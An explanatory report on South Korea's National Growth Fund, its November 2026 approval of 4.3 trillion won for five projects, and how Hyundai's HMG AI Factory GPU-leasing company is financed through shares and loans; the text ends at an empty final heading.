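# South Korea's 4.3 trillion won National Growth Fund round and Hyundai's AI computing project

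## What South Korea approved in November 2026

The National Growth Fund is a South Korean programme that invests public and private money in advanced industries such as artificial intelligence, semiconductors and robotics. On 26 November 2026 the fund management committee, which makes the final decision on individual projects, approved about 4.3 trillion won ($3.21 billion) for five of them. About half goes to HMG AI Factory. The carmaker Hyundai Motor Group set up this company to buy about 20,000 GPUs, the chips most used to train and run AI models, and lease them to the group's own firms. The rest of the money goes to an airline, a producer of circuit-board material, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a small video-game studio.

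South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), announced the result on Sunday 29 November. *Korea backs Hyundai AI project in W4.3tr growth fund approvals* (Choi, 2026) covered it in English that day. A Korean-language article on the news site iNews24, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026), gives a fuller breakdown, with the amount, form and purpose of all five projects. The fuel-cell company HD Hydrogen announced its funding on Monday 30 November. *HD Hydrogen secures $301 mil. for expansion from National Growth Fund* (Lee, 2026) reported the money as secured that day, but it was part of the same decision the FSC had announced on Sunday.

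The committee approved the funding, but payment comes later, in some cases years later. 류 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*, reported an official estimate that 13.5 trillion won would be paid out in 2027 to projects from the 2026 and 2027 rounds.

### The fund and the bodies behind it

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) is the government body that makes financial policy and oversees banks, insurers and securities firms. It launched the National Growth Fund on 11 December 2025 as a five-year programme of 150 trillion won, according to its *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). The government has since moved to enlarge the fund to 200 trillion won. The FSC has long both regulated finance and promoted investment programmes, two jobs that some countries keep separate.

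The Korea Development Bank (KDB), a state-owned policy bank, does much of the daily work. A policy bank lends where the government wants investment, and it can accept lower returns or wait longer for them than a commercial bank would. KDB manages the public half of the programme, the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, which raises its money mainly by selling government-guaranteed bonds. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman attends MOU signing and signboard unveiling event* (2025) records that the programme's secretariat is also at the bank.

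KDB in turn answers to the FSC. At a January meeting where public institutions reported their plans to the regulator, KDB chairman Park Sangjin said the goal for the year was to approve 30 trillion won, or more if industry needed it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Sangjin, KDB Chairman*. The November round brought the running total to 28.3 trillion won, or 94.3% of that goal. It also includes money for policy funds and the state's contribution to a fund open to ordinary citizens. The FSC expects the total to pass 30 trillion won before the end of December, once it counts further investment funds due to form by then.

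English-language coverage uses two names for the programme. The Korean name is 국민성장펀드, and its first word, *gungmin*, means the people of a nation, so a translator can reasonably choose "national" or "public". The FSC uses "National Growth Fund" in its English releases, and Choi follows it. Two days after Choi's article in the same newspaper, The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), a Yonhap news agency story, used the other name. "Public" is the more misleading translation because private banks and companies supply a good part of the money.

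### The five projects

The table's last column gives the part from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, where 도 or Lee reports it. Amounts are in billions of won.

| Recipient | Amount | Form of finance | Purpose | Public fund's part |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| HMG AI Factory (Hyundai Motor Group) | 2,204.1 | Shares and loans | Buy about 20,000 GPUs for a planned data centre at Saemangeum and lease them to group companies | 1,216 |
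| Korean Air | 1,100 | Loans | Build an aviation research centre in Bucheon and enlarge a drone factory in Busan | Not stated |
| Doosan | 530 | Loans | Expand production of copper-clad laminate, a base material for circuit boards, and build a research centre | Not stated |
| HD Hydrogen | 400 | Shares | Build factories for fuel cells and their components | 200 |
| NX3 Games | 95 | Investment through a separate project fund | Finance a small game developer | Not stated |
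| **Total** | **4,329.1** | | | |

The exact total is 4.33 trillion won, rounded to 4.3 trillion in headlines. Hyundai's package makes up 50.9% of it and Korean Air's loan another 25.4%, so two recipients account for just over three quarters of the round.

Choi converts 4.3 trillion won to $3.21 billion, a rate of about 1,340 won to the dollar. Other reports from the same few days used a slightly stronger won. Lee's $301 million for HD Hydrogen works out to about 1,329 won to the dollar, and Yonhap's $7.55 billion for 10 trillion won to about 1,325. At Yonhap's rate, the unrounded total is $3.27 billion. The difference of about $60 million comes from rounding and the choice of exchange rate.

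### The companies

Hyundai Motor Group is a *chaebol*, a Korean business group headed by one family. Its member companies, called affiliates, include the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia. They are separate companies with their own accounts and often their own outside shareholders, but shareholdings link them. Hyundai affiliates are on both sides of the largest deal in the announcement because they put some of the money into HMG AI Factory and will also be its customers.

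HD Hydrogen is not part of that group, despite its name. Its parent is HD Hyundai, a shipbuilding and energy group that has the same founder as the carmaker but has run separately for more than two decades. 도 describes HD Hydrogen as a subsidiary of HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering, while Lee describes it as a subsidiary of HD Hyundai. Both are correct, because HD Hyundai owns the shipbuilding company.

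Korean Air and Doosan also belong to large business groups. NX3 Games is the only small company on the list and receives about 2% of the total.

HMG AI Factory is a special-purpose company (SPC), a company set up to own and finance one project, with accounts separate from its founders'. An SPC borrows in its own name, and its lenders rely first on its assets and income for repayment. Here, those are the chips and the rent that group companies pay to use them. If the project fails, lenders cannot claim the remaining debt from Hyundai Motor or another affiliate unless that company has guaranteed it. The structure also lets outsiders, including a public fund, invest in the project without investing in Hyundai Motor.

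The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first developed them to draw images on a screen. They also suit AI training, which consists largely of multiplying very big tables of numbers, because that work can be split into simple calculations that run at the same time. Hyundai's companies intend to use the chips on models for self-driving cars and robots, a field that the FSC and the industry call physical AI. The purchase is the first step in a wider 9 trillion won plan for Saemangeum, an industrial zone on reclaimed land in North Jeolla Province.

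### Loans and shares

The round combines debt and equity. A lender receives interest and repayment on dates set by contract, but no share of the prof
its money helps produce. A shareholder owns part of the company, has no promise of repayment, and gains or loses with the value of the business. If the company fails, lenders collect first and shareholders get whatever remains, which is often nothing.

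HMG AI Factory has 440.8 billion won of equity and 1,763.3 billion won of loans, a ratio of about 20 to 80. Suppose a company with the same ratio raises 20 won from shareholders and 80 won from lenders, and spends it all on equipment. If it closes and the equipment sells for 90 won, the lenders recover their 80 and the shareholders get 10, half of what they put in. If the equipment sells for only 70, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose 10. If the business prospers, the lenders still receive 80 plus interest, and the shareholders get all of the extra value.

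Across the five projects, loans come to 3,393.3 billion won, or 78% of the total. Direct share purchases make up 19%. The National Growth Fund invests the remaining 2% indirectly in the studio NX3 Games, through a project fund.

HD Hydrogen's shares fall somewhere between the two kinds. They are redeemable convertible preferred shares, which investors can exchange for ordinary shares if the company does well or, under certain conditions, return for repayment. They formally count as equity, but ordinary shareholders have no such right to repayment.

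None of the five projects receives a grant. A public loan helps the borrower mostly through a lower interest rate, and the FSC describes the Hyundai loans as low-interest. On 1,763.3 billion won, each percentage point below the market rate would save the borrower about 17.6 billion won a year, a subsidy far smaller than the headline figure.

### How much of the total is public money

The announced 4.3 trillion won includes money from private lenders and investors, and from the recipient's own group, so state support is only part of the total.

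The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund provides 1,216 billion won, or 55%, of the Hyundai package. Private financial institutions lend 763.3 billion won. Hyundai affiliates provide the remaining 224.8 billion won, so a tenth of the approved finance is Hyundai's own money. HD Hydrogen gets 200 billion won from the public fund and 200 billion won from private investors.

도 gives no such split for Korean Air, Doosan or NX3 Games, which together receive 1,725 billion won. The public fund's part of the round could therefore be anywhere from 1,416 billion won (33% of the total), if none of that sum is public, to 3,141 billion won (73%), if all of it is. At least 27% of the headline amount is not public money.

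Some evidence favours the upper end. Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air’s Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans* describes the airline's finance as an $830 million loan from South Korea, which is the full 1.1 trillion won. The fund has also made large loans without private partners before. In its August 2026 round, it lent 560 billion won to Doosan Tesna, a chip-testing company, entirely from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund. But a trade magazine's one-line description is weak evidence of who the lenders are, and private institutions shared the lending to Hyundai in November. If they took the same share of the Korean Air and Doosan loans, the public part of the round would be roughly 2.3 or 2.4 trillion won, a little over half.

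The August round also shows why totals from different months do not compare well. The committee backed seven projects that month. *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자…피지컬AI 키운다* (도, 2026) put the total at 1.19 trillion won, while *국민성장펀드, 로봇·K콘텐츠 집중 지원...누적 17.9조 원 승인* (김, 2026) put it at 1.6 trillion. Both figures are correct. The seven amounts from the public fund add up to exactly 1.19 trillion won. Private investors were to add 200 billion won to Wonik Robotics, a robotics company, and 170 billion won to CJ 4DPlex, a cinema-technology company, which brings the total to 1.56 trillion.

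November's 4.3 trillion won includes private money, as the broader method does. The round looks more than three and a half times as large as August's when compared with the narrower August figure, but it is about 2.8 times as large when both totals include private money. If only public money is counted, it would be between 1.2 and 2.6 times as large, depending on who is lending to Korean Air and Doosan and who is funding the NX3 Games investment.

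An approved amount also does not always cover the whole cost of a project. Doosan Tesna's 560 billion won in August went towards factories that cost 855.4 billion won, and LG Energy Solution, a battery maker, borrowed 300 billion won towards equipment worth 376.9 billion won.

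## How the National Growth Fund raises money and decides where it goes

South Korea borrows most of the public money in the National Growth Fund through guaranteed bonds that KDB sells for the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund. Under the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), this public half supplies 75 trillion won over five years, and companies, financial institutions and individual investors supply another 75 trillion. The state budget adds 1 trillion won for 2026. That money is subordinated, so it absorbs losses before other investors lose anything.

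Banks, insurers and pension funds contribute to the private 75 trillion won voluntarily, one project or investment fund at a time, rather than in advance. Private lenders did this when they put 763.3 billion won into the Hyundai package. Officials described the private half as a minimum target that could rise with market conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund* (2025). The headline 150 trillion won is therefore the amount the government hopes to arrange by 2030, and half of it depends on decisions private investors have yet to make.

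The fund's planned size grew quickly before it started. In March 2025 the government proposed a 20-year public fund of up to 50 trillion won, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *SOUTH KOREAN GOVERNMENT ANNOUNCES 「PLAN TO ESTABLISH HIGH-TECH STRATEGIC INDUSTRY FUND」* (2025). Financial News' *National Growth Fund 150 Trillion+α... Foundation for Korea's Future* (2025) reported that President Lee Jae Myung later planned a combined public and private programme of 100 trillion won, then raised it to more than 150 trillion in September.

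The National Assembly amended the Korea Development Bank (KDB) Act on 27 August 2025 to authorise the new fund, and also raised the ceiling on KDB's own capital by 50%, according to MLex's *South Korea approves plan to sharply raise financial support for AI sector* (2025). The Assembly had to pass a separate guarantee motion to commit the state to repaying any particular bond, and it did so before the fund began work.

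### What the guarantee does

A fund that finances young chip companies and unbuilt data centres would normally have to pay a high interest rate on its bonds, because some of those projects will fail. With a guarantee from the South Korean state, investors can ignore the projects and look only at the state's credit. The fund can then borrow at close to the government's own rate and pass that rate on to companies.

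If a guarantee lowered the interest rate by one percentage point, it would save 180 billion won a year on 18 trillion won of bonds, the most that KDB expects to sell in 2027. The projects would be just as risky, but the state would bear the risk that bondholders would otherwise have charged for.

KDB can borrow cheaply even without this guarantee. Article 32 of its founding act requires the government to cover any annual loss that exceeds the bank's reserves. Seoghoon Kang, a former KDB chairman, cited that article in a presentation and noted that the bank's credit ratings have historically matched the state's. The explicit guarantee therefore probably saves less than it would for an ordinary borrower. But a separate fund also lets KDB support much riskier investments than it would want to finance from its own capital.

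Officials chose this structure partly because grants would have cost the budget more. In 2024 the government started a programme of low-interest loans for the semiconductor industry, worth 17 trillion won over three years. Kim Ki-tae, the FSC official who designed it and then worked on the National Growth Fund, said in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that some people had wanted direct subsidies, but public finances could not support them on a large scale. Loans cut companies' financing costs with relatively little government spending, and he considered them more effective than subsidies.

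Kim is right that a loan needs less cash from the budget at the start. But a guarantee, which costs the treasury nothing in a good year, could cost it a great deal in a bad one, and it does not appear in the ordinary national debt figures unless the state has to pay. 안 (2026), in *국가보증·공공기관 부채 눈덩이…'그림자 부채' 4년뒤 1천155조*, reported that state-guaranteed debt was set to grow by more than 30 trillion won a year because of this fund and a new series of bonds for investment in the United States. Together with the debts of public institutions, it would reach 1,155 trillion won in four years. The increase is easy to miss because, as 김 (2026) pointed out in *채무비율 낮아져도 빚 부담은 눈덩이…호황기 추가 세수 어디에 쓰나*, the semiconductor boom has raised tax revenue and sharply lowered the official debt ratio while guaranteed debt has kept rising.

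### Who pays when a project fails

If a company borrows from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and cannot repay, the fund recovers what it can from the company's assets. Interest and profits from other projects may cover the rest. Under the FSC's 2025 design, KDB also contributes enough of its own money to pay the interest on the bonds. The fund needs this money because bondholders expect interest from the first year, while a stake in a young company may earn nothing for a decade.

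If all of that falls short, the state pays the bondholders, so taxpayers carry the final risk on the public half. Private banks that lend alongside the fund bear the losses on their own loans.

The government places some budget money in investment funds alongside private money and takes the first losses. One of these funds, open to ordinary citizens, was to raise 600 billion won from the public, and subordinated government money would bring it to 720 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Growth Investment, Shinhan, and Woori Selected as Indirect Investment Managers*. If we ignore fees and treat the fund as a single pool, its investments could fall by 120 billion won before the public lost anything. If they fell by 180 billion, a quarter of their value, the state would lose its entire 120 billion and citizens would lose 60 billion, or 10% of what they put in. In June 2026,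 the Financial Services Commission cited strong demand and announced a second fund of about 600 billion won for the third quarter (*FSC Chairman holds meeting with public participatory growth fund operators*, 2026).

The government contributes a larger share of the money where investors must wait longest for returns. It planned a 15-year fund of 880 billion won for technologies such as next-generation semiconductors and new drugs. The Asia Business Daily reported that 680 billion won, or 77%, would come from policy money and the other 200 billion won from private investors.

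The FSC has also made it cheaper for banks to take part. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their assets, with each asset multiplied by a "risk weight". Kim said the regulator had cut the weight for qualifying policy funds from 400% to 100%. At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank that invests 100 won in such a fund now needs 8 won of capital instead of 32. The FSC also reduced the liability that financial institutions face when such investments go wrong. These changes help to draw in private money, but they put the FSC's two roles in conflict because they also leave banks with less capital against the same possible loss.

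### The four channels

The money reaches companies in four ways. The table gives the FSC's five-year plan and the plan for 2026, in trillions of won.

| Channel | Five years | 2026 | Use |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Direct investment | 15 | 3 | Buy shares in a company or SPC |
| Indirect investment | 35 | 7 | Put money into funds whose private managers choose companies |
| Infrastructure finance | 50 | 10 | Invest in or lend to power, water and data-centre projects |
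| Low-interest loans | 50 | 10 | Lend for factories, equipment, and research and development |
| **Total** | **150** | **30** | |

Direct investment is the smallest channel and the biggest change from earlier policy. Previous government funds gave money to private managers, who typically invested 5 or 6 billion won at a time and looked for quick, safe returns, according to Kim. The National Growth Fund can put several hundred billion won into one company. It can also take a stake in an SPC that builds a factory or buys equipment, as it is doing with HMG AI Factory. The government's 2025 plan, as summarised by BKL, gave the example of an SPC in which the fund would hold non-voting shares. Such a stake would expose public money to the business's gains and losses but leave management to the company.

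Indirect investment still relies on private managers and takes longer. In February 2026 the FSC announced three firms to manage 450 billion won of budget money: Korea Growth Investment, Shinhan Asset Management and Woori Asset Management. They and KDB then choose other managers, who raise more money from institutions and pick the companies. The government planned to combine the 450 billion won with 1.5 trillion won from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and attract more than 5.5 trillion won from private investors, or about 2.8 won for each won of public money.

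By late May, KDB and Shinhan had chosen 11 of these managers to run funds totalling 2.44 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Indirect Investment GPs Finalized*. The managers still had to raise the private share.

Some of the funds are "blind", meaning investors commit money before they know which companies will receive it. Others are project funds, set up for a particular investment, such as the one in NX3 Games. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the 2026 plan for a 5.6 trillion won group of policy funds put 70% into blind funds and 30% into project funds.

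Infrastructure finance pays for facilities that several companies may need but none wants to build alone. Applications for 2026 included a plant to reuse wastewater from semiconductor factories in Pyeongtaek and floating solar panels for a national AI computing centre. The low-interest loans go to individual companies. The original plan set their rates at 2 to 3%, roughly what the government paid on its own bonds. Private banks can join a loan when a project needs a lot of money.

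The FSC said in September 2025 that the programme would supply more money as investment than as credit. In the table, direct and indirect investment together come to 50 trillion won, the same as low-interest loans, so the FSC's statement holds only if much of the infrastructure money takes the form of shares. Loans also dominated the November round, and its largest deals were closer to ordinary bank lending than to venture capital, though one round is a small sample.

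Kim Sang-bong, an economist at Hansung University, warned when the fund opened that financially weak companies might use cheap loans to replace old debt rather than to grow. The government's March 2025 plan had already ruled out loans for day-to-day expenses or repaying existing debt, which stops direct refinancing. But a company that was going to build a factory anyway can finance it with a public loan and use the cash it saves to repay its bank. Preventing this indirect refinancing requires judging what the company would have done without the loan.

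### From proposal to megaproject

Demand exceeded the size of the fund before it made its first investment. By December 2025, local governments, ministries and companies had submitted more than 100 proposals, worth about 153 trillion won. The government wanted to set priorities because of this demand, though many proposals were early ideas and the total is a poor guide to how many sound projects exist.

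It does this with lists of megaprojects, the projects and project groups that it names as priorities. FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon presented a list of seven to the president on 19 December 2025, as described in The Asia Business Daily's *First Investment of 150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund Targets Seven Projects*. They were:

- support for a Korean rival to the US chip designer Nvidia;
- a national AI computing centre;
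- offshore wind power in South Jeolla Province;
- a factory in Ulsan for materials used in solid-state batteries;
- a plant in North Chungcheong Province for power semiconductors, which control electric current;
- a factory in Pyeongtaek to manufacture advanced AI chips;
- energy supply for the semiconductor cluster in Yongin.

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) added six more on 14 April 2026. Its *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) lists them as biotechnology and vaccines, OLED displays, future mobility and defence, "sovereign" AI (models and data centres under South Korean control), energy infrastructure, and the development of Saemangeum. The Saemangeum entry covers robotics, hydrogen, AI and energy, and refers to Hyundai Motor Group's 9 trillion won plan.

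The government chose the seven December projects mainly for their importance to leading industries. In April it gave more weight to how soon money would produce visible results, according to Financial News' *National Growth Fund's Second Round* (2026). It planned to put around 10 trillion won into the six new areas, starting as early as May. The Hyundai plan suited the emphasis on quick results because a large company had already committed to the site and could start by buying equipment.

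A project on the list still needs the fund's approval to receive money. By March 2026 the fund had approved 6.6 trillion won for four of the seven December projects. The committee's decision on Hyundai came on 26 November, just over seven months after Saemangeum was listed, and covers only the computing company, a fraction of the whole plan. Listing does give a project political priority and, under rules the government adopted in March, a way around the normal limits on lending.

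Companies can also apply without being on the list. Most such deals have reached the fund through KDB and the big financial groups, and the FSC acknowledged in April that these institutions tend to look at a company's finances more than its technology. They may therefore overlook a promising company with few assets. The FSC's remedy was a new group of venture capital firms, private equity firms and ministries that would look for candidates. Until that group produces results, established companies have an advantage before any committee compares projects.

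### The committees

The investment review committee then examines each project's business case. Its subcommittees for different industries are made up of people from private financial institutions, industry and KDB's staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch Ceremony and Strategic Committee Advisory Meeting Held* (2025). Projects that use money from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund then go to the fund management committee for a second review.

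The government's March 2025 plan proposed seven members for the fund management committee. A standing committee of the National Assembly would recommend two. The finance minister, the industry minister, the FSC chairman and the head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry would recommend one each, and KDB's chairman would nominate one of the bank's staff. The government and its own bank would therefore choose four of the seven. A later commentary, The Asia Business Daily's *The Importance of a Governance Structure with Independence and Expertise*, described the planned committee as a body of private-sector experts and criticised the government's outline as vague. The two descriptions are compatible because the government's nominees could be private-sector experts.

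A separate strategy committee advises on the fund's direction but has no vote on individual projects. FSC chairman Lee co-chairs it with Seo Jung-jin of the drug maker Celltrion and Park Hyeon-joo of the financial group Mirae Asset. Its 20 members also include two representatives of regional and youth interests, five vice ministers and ten people from finance and industry. Both business co-chairs run groups in sectors that the programme supports or relies on, which is a good reason to keep the committee out of decisions on individual projects.

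Financial groups agreed to lend more than ten specialists to the secretariat at KDB, which prepares the fund's work. The FSC has its own promotion team, with officials on loan from ten ministries. Kim said officials now hear directly from companies and technical experts, which he described as an advantage over earlier programmes. This arrangement also means that much the same institutions find projects, review them and lend to them, which can speed up decisions but leaves fewer people in a position to object to weak ones.

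### Limits on lending

On 5 March 2026, the government and KDB settled detailed rules for the fund. 류 (2026) reported in *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다* that a single company may normally receive up to 10 trillion won in loans and guarantees over the life of the programme, and no more than 2 trillion won in a year. For a megaproject, the fund can ignore the limit or set a different one after a special review.

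The normal limit is already generous, since five companies could use the whole 50 trillion won budget for such support without breaking it. The exemption matters mostly for the largest borrowers, and 류 named the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix as likely beneficiaries. Hyundai did not need the exemption in November, because its computing company is to borrow 1 trillion won from the public fund, half the annual limit.

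Other rules cap the fund's share of a project's cost. When it lends together with private institutions, it provides 50 to 60%. When it acts alone on a project with a strong policy purpose, it can provide up to 90%. The loans of 2026 are consistent with these figures:

- **HMG AI Factory:** the public fund provides 57% of the loans, alongside private lenders.
- **Doosan Tesna:** the public fund lent 65% of the cost of its new factories, without private lenders.
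- **LG Energy Solution:** the public fund lent 80% of the cost of its equipment, also without private lenders.

The 90% rule appeals to companies because, as someone in the industry told 류, a firm can now expand its plant with only 10% of the cost in its own capital. But that 10% can leave the public lender with little protection. If a company builds a 1 trillion won factory with 900 billion won of public money and later has to sell it for 800 billion, the company loses its 100 billion and the fund loses another 100 billion. If private lenders had also financed the factory, they would have shared the fund's loss and had their own reasons to question the factory's price. A project with a strong policy purpose and no private lender gets the largest public share and the least outside scrutiny.

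The March rules limit both the amount of funding and what it can support. They list 90 technologies in 12 fields, some in great detail. Memory-chip projects, for example, qualify for priority if they involve DRAM made with processes of 16 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Precise thresholds make it harder to present an ordinary factory as an advanced one, but they go out of date quickly, and the most advanced companies will easily meet most of them.

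The government also aims to place at least 40% of the money outside the Seoul metropolitan area, where most advanced industry is located. That comes to 60 trillion won of the original 150 trillion, and 12 trillion in 2026. Kim called the target very challenging. Large projects on provincial sites make it much easier to reach. If the whole Hyundai package counts, Saemangeum alone supplies 18% of the 2026 amount. This gives the government a reason to favour such projects largely regardless of whether a data centre works better there than elsewhere.

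### Expansion and the 2027 bonds

In July 2026, seven months after the fund opened, the FSC told the president that it would increase the fund from 150 trillion to 200 trillion won and extend it to industries such as aerospace. *국민성장펀드 200조로 늘려 매년 10조씩 더…우주항공 등도 지원* (강, 2026) described the increase as an extra 10 trillion won a year. The annual total is to rise from 30 trillion to 40 trillion won in 2027, and direct investment from 3 trillion to at least 5 trillion. *국민성장펀드 연 40조로 확대…미래산업에 돈줄 튼다* (이데일리, 2026) reported that the government's 2027 budget proposal again included about 1 trillion won for the fund.

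The yearly figures of 30 trillion won for one year and 40 trillion for each of the other four add up to 190 trillion, 10 trillion short of the new total. If approvals for 2026 end close to the original goal, the fund will have to average about 42.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach 200 trillion. 이데일리's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reported that there were already calls in November to settle the principles for investment before expanding the fund.

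The bond plan gives a better idea of how fast money will move. KDB asked for a guarantee on up to 18 trillion won of bonds in 2027, plus interest, and the FSC approved an opinion on the request on 12 August 2026. Most of the total, 13.5 trillion won, is for project payments expected that year, 류 reported. Another 2.8 trillion would replace earlier bonds, and 1.6 trillion would cover short-term cash needs. The parts add up to slightly less than 18 trillion because of rounding. KDB may sell less than the limit.

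The 2.8 trillion won for replacement will refinance bonds that fall due in 2027. Those bonds must have terms of about two years or less, because the fund opened only in December 2025. The new bonds could run for as long as 19 years, and many of the projects will take a decade to pay off. Short-term borrowing is often cheaper at first, but when the bonds mature, KDB has to sell new ones at the market interest rate. The guarantee protects bondholders from default, but it does not protect the fund from a rise in rates.

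The fund pays out much of its money well after approving it. If it approves 30 trillion won in 2026 and 40 trillion in 2027, and half of each comes from the public side, the public commitment for the two years will be 35 trillion. The 13.5 trillion won to be paid in 2027 would be a little under 40% of that. The fund will have paid some of the rest in 2026, but will pay much of it in 2028 or later. The delay is normal, because a company building a factory draws its loan as the work proceeds, and an investment fund asks for money when it has found something to buy. So an announcement such as November's has little immediate effect on bond sales, and a project can still shrink or fail before the fund has paid the full amount.

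To sell the 2027 bonds with a state guarantee, KDB must apply to the finance ministry and then get the consent of the cabinet and the National Assembly, even if the FSC supports it. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026), but consent to a state guarantee is a separate decision. The budget deal also includes a new Future Fund, which is separate from the guarantee and will direct extra tax revenue from the semiconductor industry into growth and regional development (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026).

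The Assembly's consent to the guarantee for 2027 was unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026, so the 18 trillion won is best treated as a request for now. A refusal looks unlikely, because the Assembly has backed the programme before and the government relies on these bonds to expand it. A delay seems more likely, and would most affect projects like Hyundai's, which have been approved but are still waiting for much of their money.

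## How the Hyundai computing company is financed

The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund will be the largest single shareholder in HMG AI Factory and a major lender to it. Hyundai affiliates will supply a tenth of the company's 2,204.1 billion won in financing, but together they will own just over half of its shares. The table shows the amounts in billions of won.

| Source | Shares | Loans | Total | Part of package |
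|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 216.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,216.0 | 55.2% |
| Private financial institutions | 0 | 763.3 | 763.3 | 34.6% |
| Hyundai AutoEver | 114.6 | 0 | 114.6 | 5.2% |
| Other Hyundai affiliates | 110.2 | 0 | 110.2 | 5.0% |
| **Total** | **440.8** | **1,763.3** | **2,204.1** | **100%** |

The two Hyundai rows are based on a stock-exchange filing by Hyundai AutoEver, the group's IT services company. AutoEver would pay 114.608 billion won for 1,146,080 shares, a 26% stake, according to *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 1146억원 투자…GPUaaS 사업 진출* (남, 2026). At that price of 100,000 won a share, the stake implies a total of 4,408,000 shares worth 440.8 billion won, which matches the total 도 gave a month later. The affiliates' 224.8 billion won therefore buys 51% of the company, and the public fund's 216 billion won buys 49%. Of the affiliates' 51%, those other than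 AutoEver have 25%, or 110.2 billion won.

AutoEver's board met on 30 October, according to 이데일리's *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 인프라 사업에 1146억 출자* (2026), nearly four weeks before the fund management committee voted. The matching totals suggest that Hyundai and the fund had settled the size of the equity by then, and companies normally negotiate a deal of this size before they ask for approval. Also on 30 October, 송 (2026) reported in *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* that the group was working out financial support with KDB and other institutions under an earlier memorandum of understanding.

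### Who holds the shares

Hyundai named five affiliates that would invest in the data-centre project: Hyundai Motor, Kia, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, the builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction, and AutoEver. The project has two companies. HMG AI Factory will own and run the chips, and a separate special-purpose company (SPC) will put up the building and its infrastructure. AutoEver's place is clear, but the other four affiliates may own shares in HMG AI Factory, the SPC or both. Press reports do not include a breakdown of the remaining 25%.

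AutoEver's leading role is unusual for the group. In April 2026 five affiliates disclosed stakes in HMG Future Complex, a new property-leasing company that will own a research centre in Seoul, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Invest KRW 8 Trillion* reported. Hyundai Motor took 36.1% and Kia 29.5%, according to a broker's note, *8조원 규모의 HMG 퓨처 콤플렉스 투자* (2026). The carmakers will also be the main customers of HMG AI Factory, but AutoEver, a much smaller company, is taking the largest stake of any Hyundai affiliate. Its investment equals 6.1% of its equity at the end of 2025 and adds a new business, renting out computing power, to its older work of building and running IT systems.

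With 51%, the affiliates can outvote the public fund on ordinary matters such as choosing directors, if they vote together. South Korean company law requires two thirds of the votes cast for a merger or a change to the company's articles, so the fund could block either if its shares carry votes. The government's 2025 plan gave the example of a non-voting stake in a special purpose company, but company law normally caps non-voting shares at a quarter of the total, so at least some of the fund's 49% can probably vote.

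AutoEver will pay for its shares in six instalments, the last due on 31 December 2031, though both the schedule and the final stake may change. If the other shareholders follow the same timetable, the computing company will receive an average of about 73 billion won of equity a year. That schedule would suit a building, which takes years to construct, better than chips, which a supplier can deliver all at once.

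So the company will either buy its 20,000 GPUs in batches or borrow well ahead of its shareholders' payments. Buying in batches would let it get newer chips later and keep the ratio of debt to equity near 80 to 20 throughout. Borrowing early would provide the computing power sooner, but there would be less shareholder money to absorb losses in the first years, when lenders are owed the most, and lenders would depend on the shareholders' promise to pay the rest.

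### From chips to rent

The rent that group companies pay must first cover running costs such as electricity and staff, then interest and repayments on the company's loans. Whatever remains belongs to the shareholders.

The chips will probably come from Nvidia. Jin Eun-sook, head of information technology at Hyundai Motor and Kia, said in August that the group was securing as many GPUs as it needed through its partnership with Nvidia (설, 2026, *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보*). Hyundai has not named the GPU model for this purchase (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*).

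The group also buys chips outright. In July 2026 AutoEver disclosed contracts worth 304.35 billion won to supply GPU servers to Hyundai Motor and Kia, according to the index provider Akrostec (2026). Under a supply contract, the carmaker pays for the servers and bears the loss if they sit idle or go out of date, whereas the owner of leased servers may bear some of that loss, depending on the contract.

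Under a take-or-pay contract, the affiliates would have to pay for a fixed number of chips whether they use them or not. Lenders like such contracts because the rent then depends much more on the credit of Hyundai Motor or Kia than on how much the chips are used. If the affiliates instead pay only for the hours they use, a slow year in self-driving research would reduce the company's income while its loan payments stayed the same.

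Press reports do not give the length of the leases, the price or any minimum payment. Nam described a service that lets businesses use as much GPU capacity as they need without buying chips, which sounds more like payment by use. But that was a general description of the business, and a lender providing hundreds of billions of won would normally want some guaranteed income. It was also unclear in October how much capacity would go to customers outside the group. Choi, writing after the approval, mentioned only group companies.

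AutoEver plans to provide the service from other sites until the Saemangeum centre opens, which Hyundai expects in early 2030. Otherwise, a GPU bought in 2027 and stored until 2030 would earn nothing in what are probably its most valuable years.

### What an hour of computing costs

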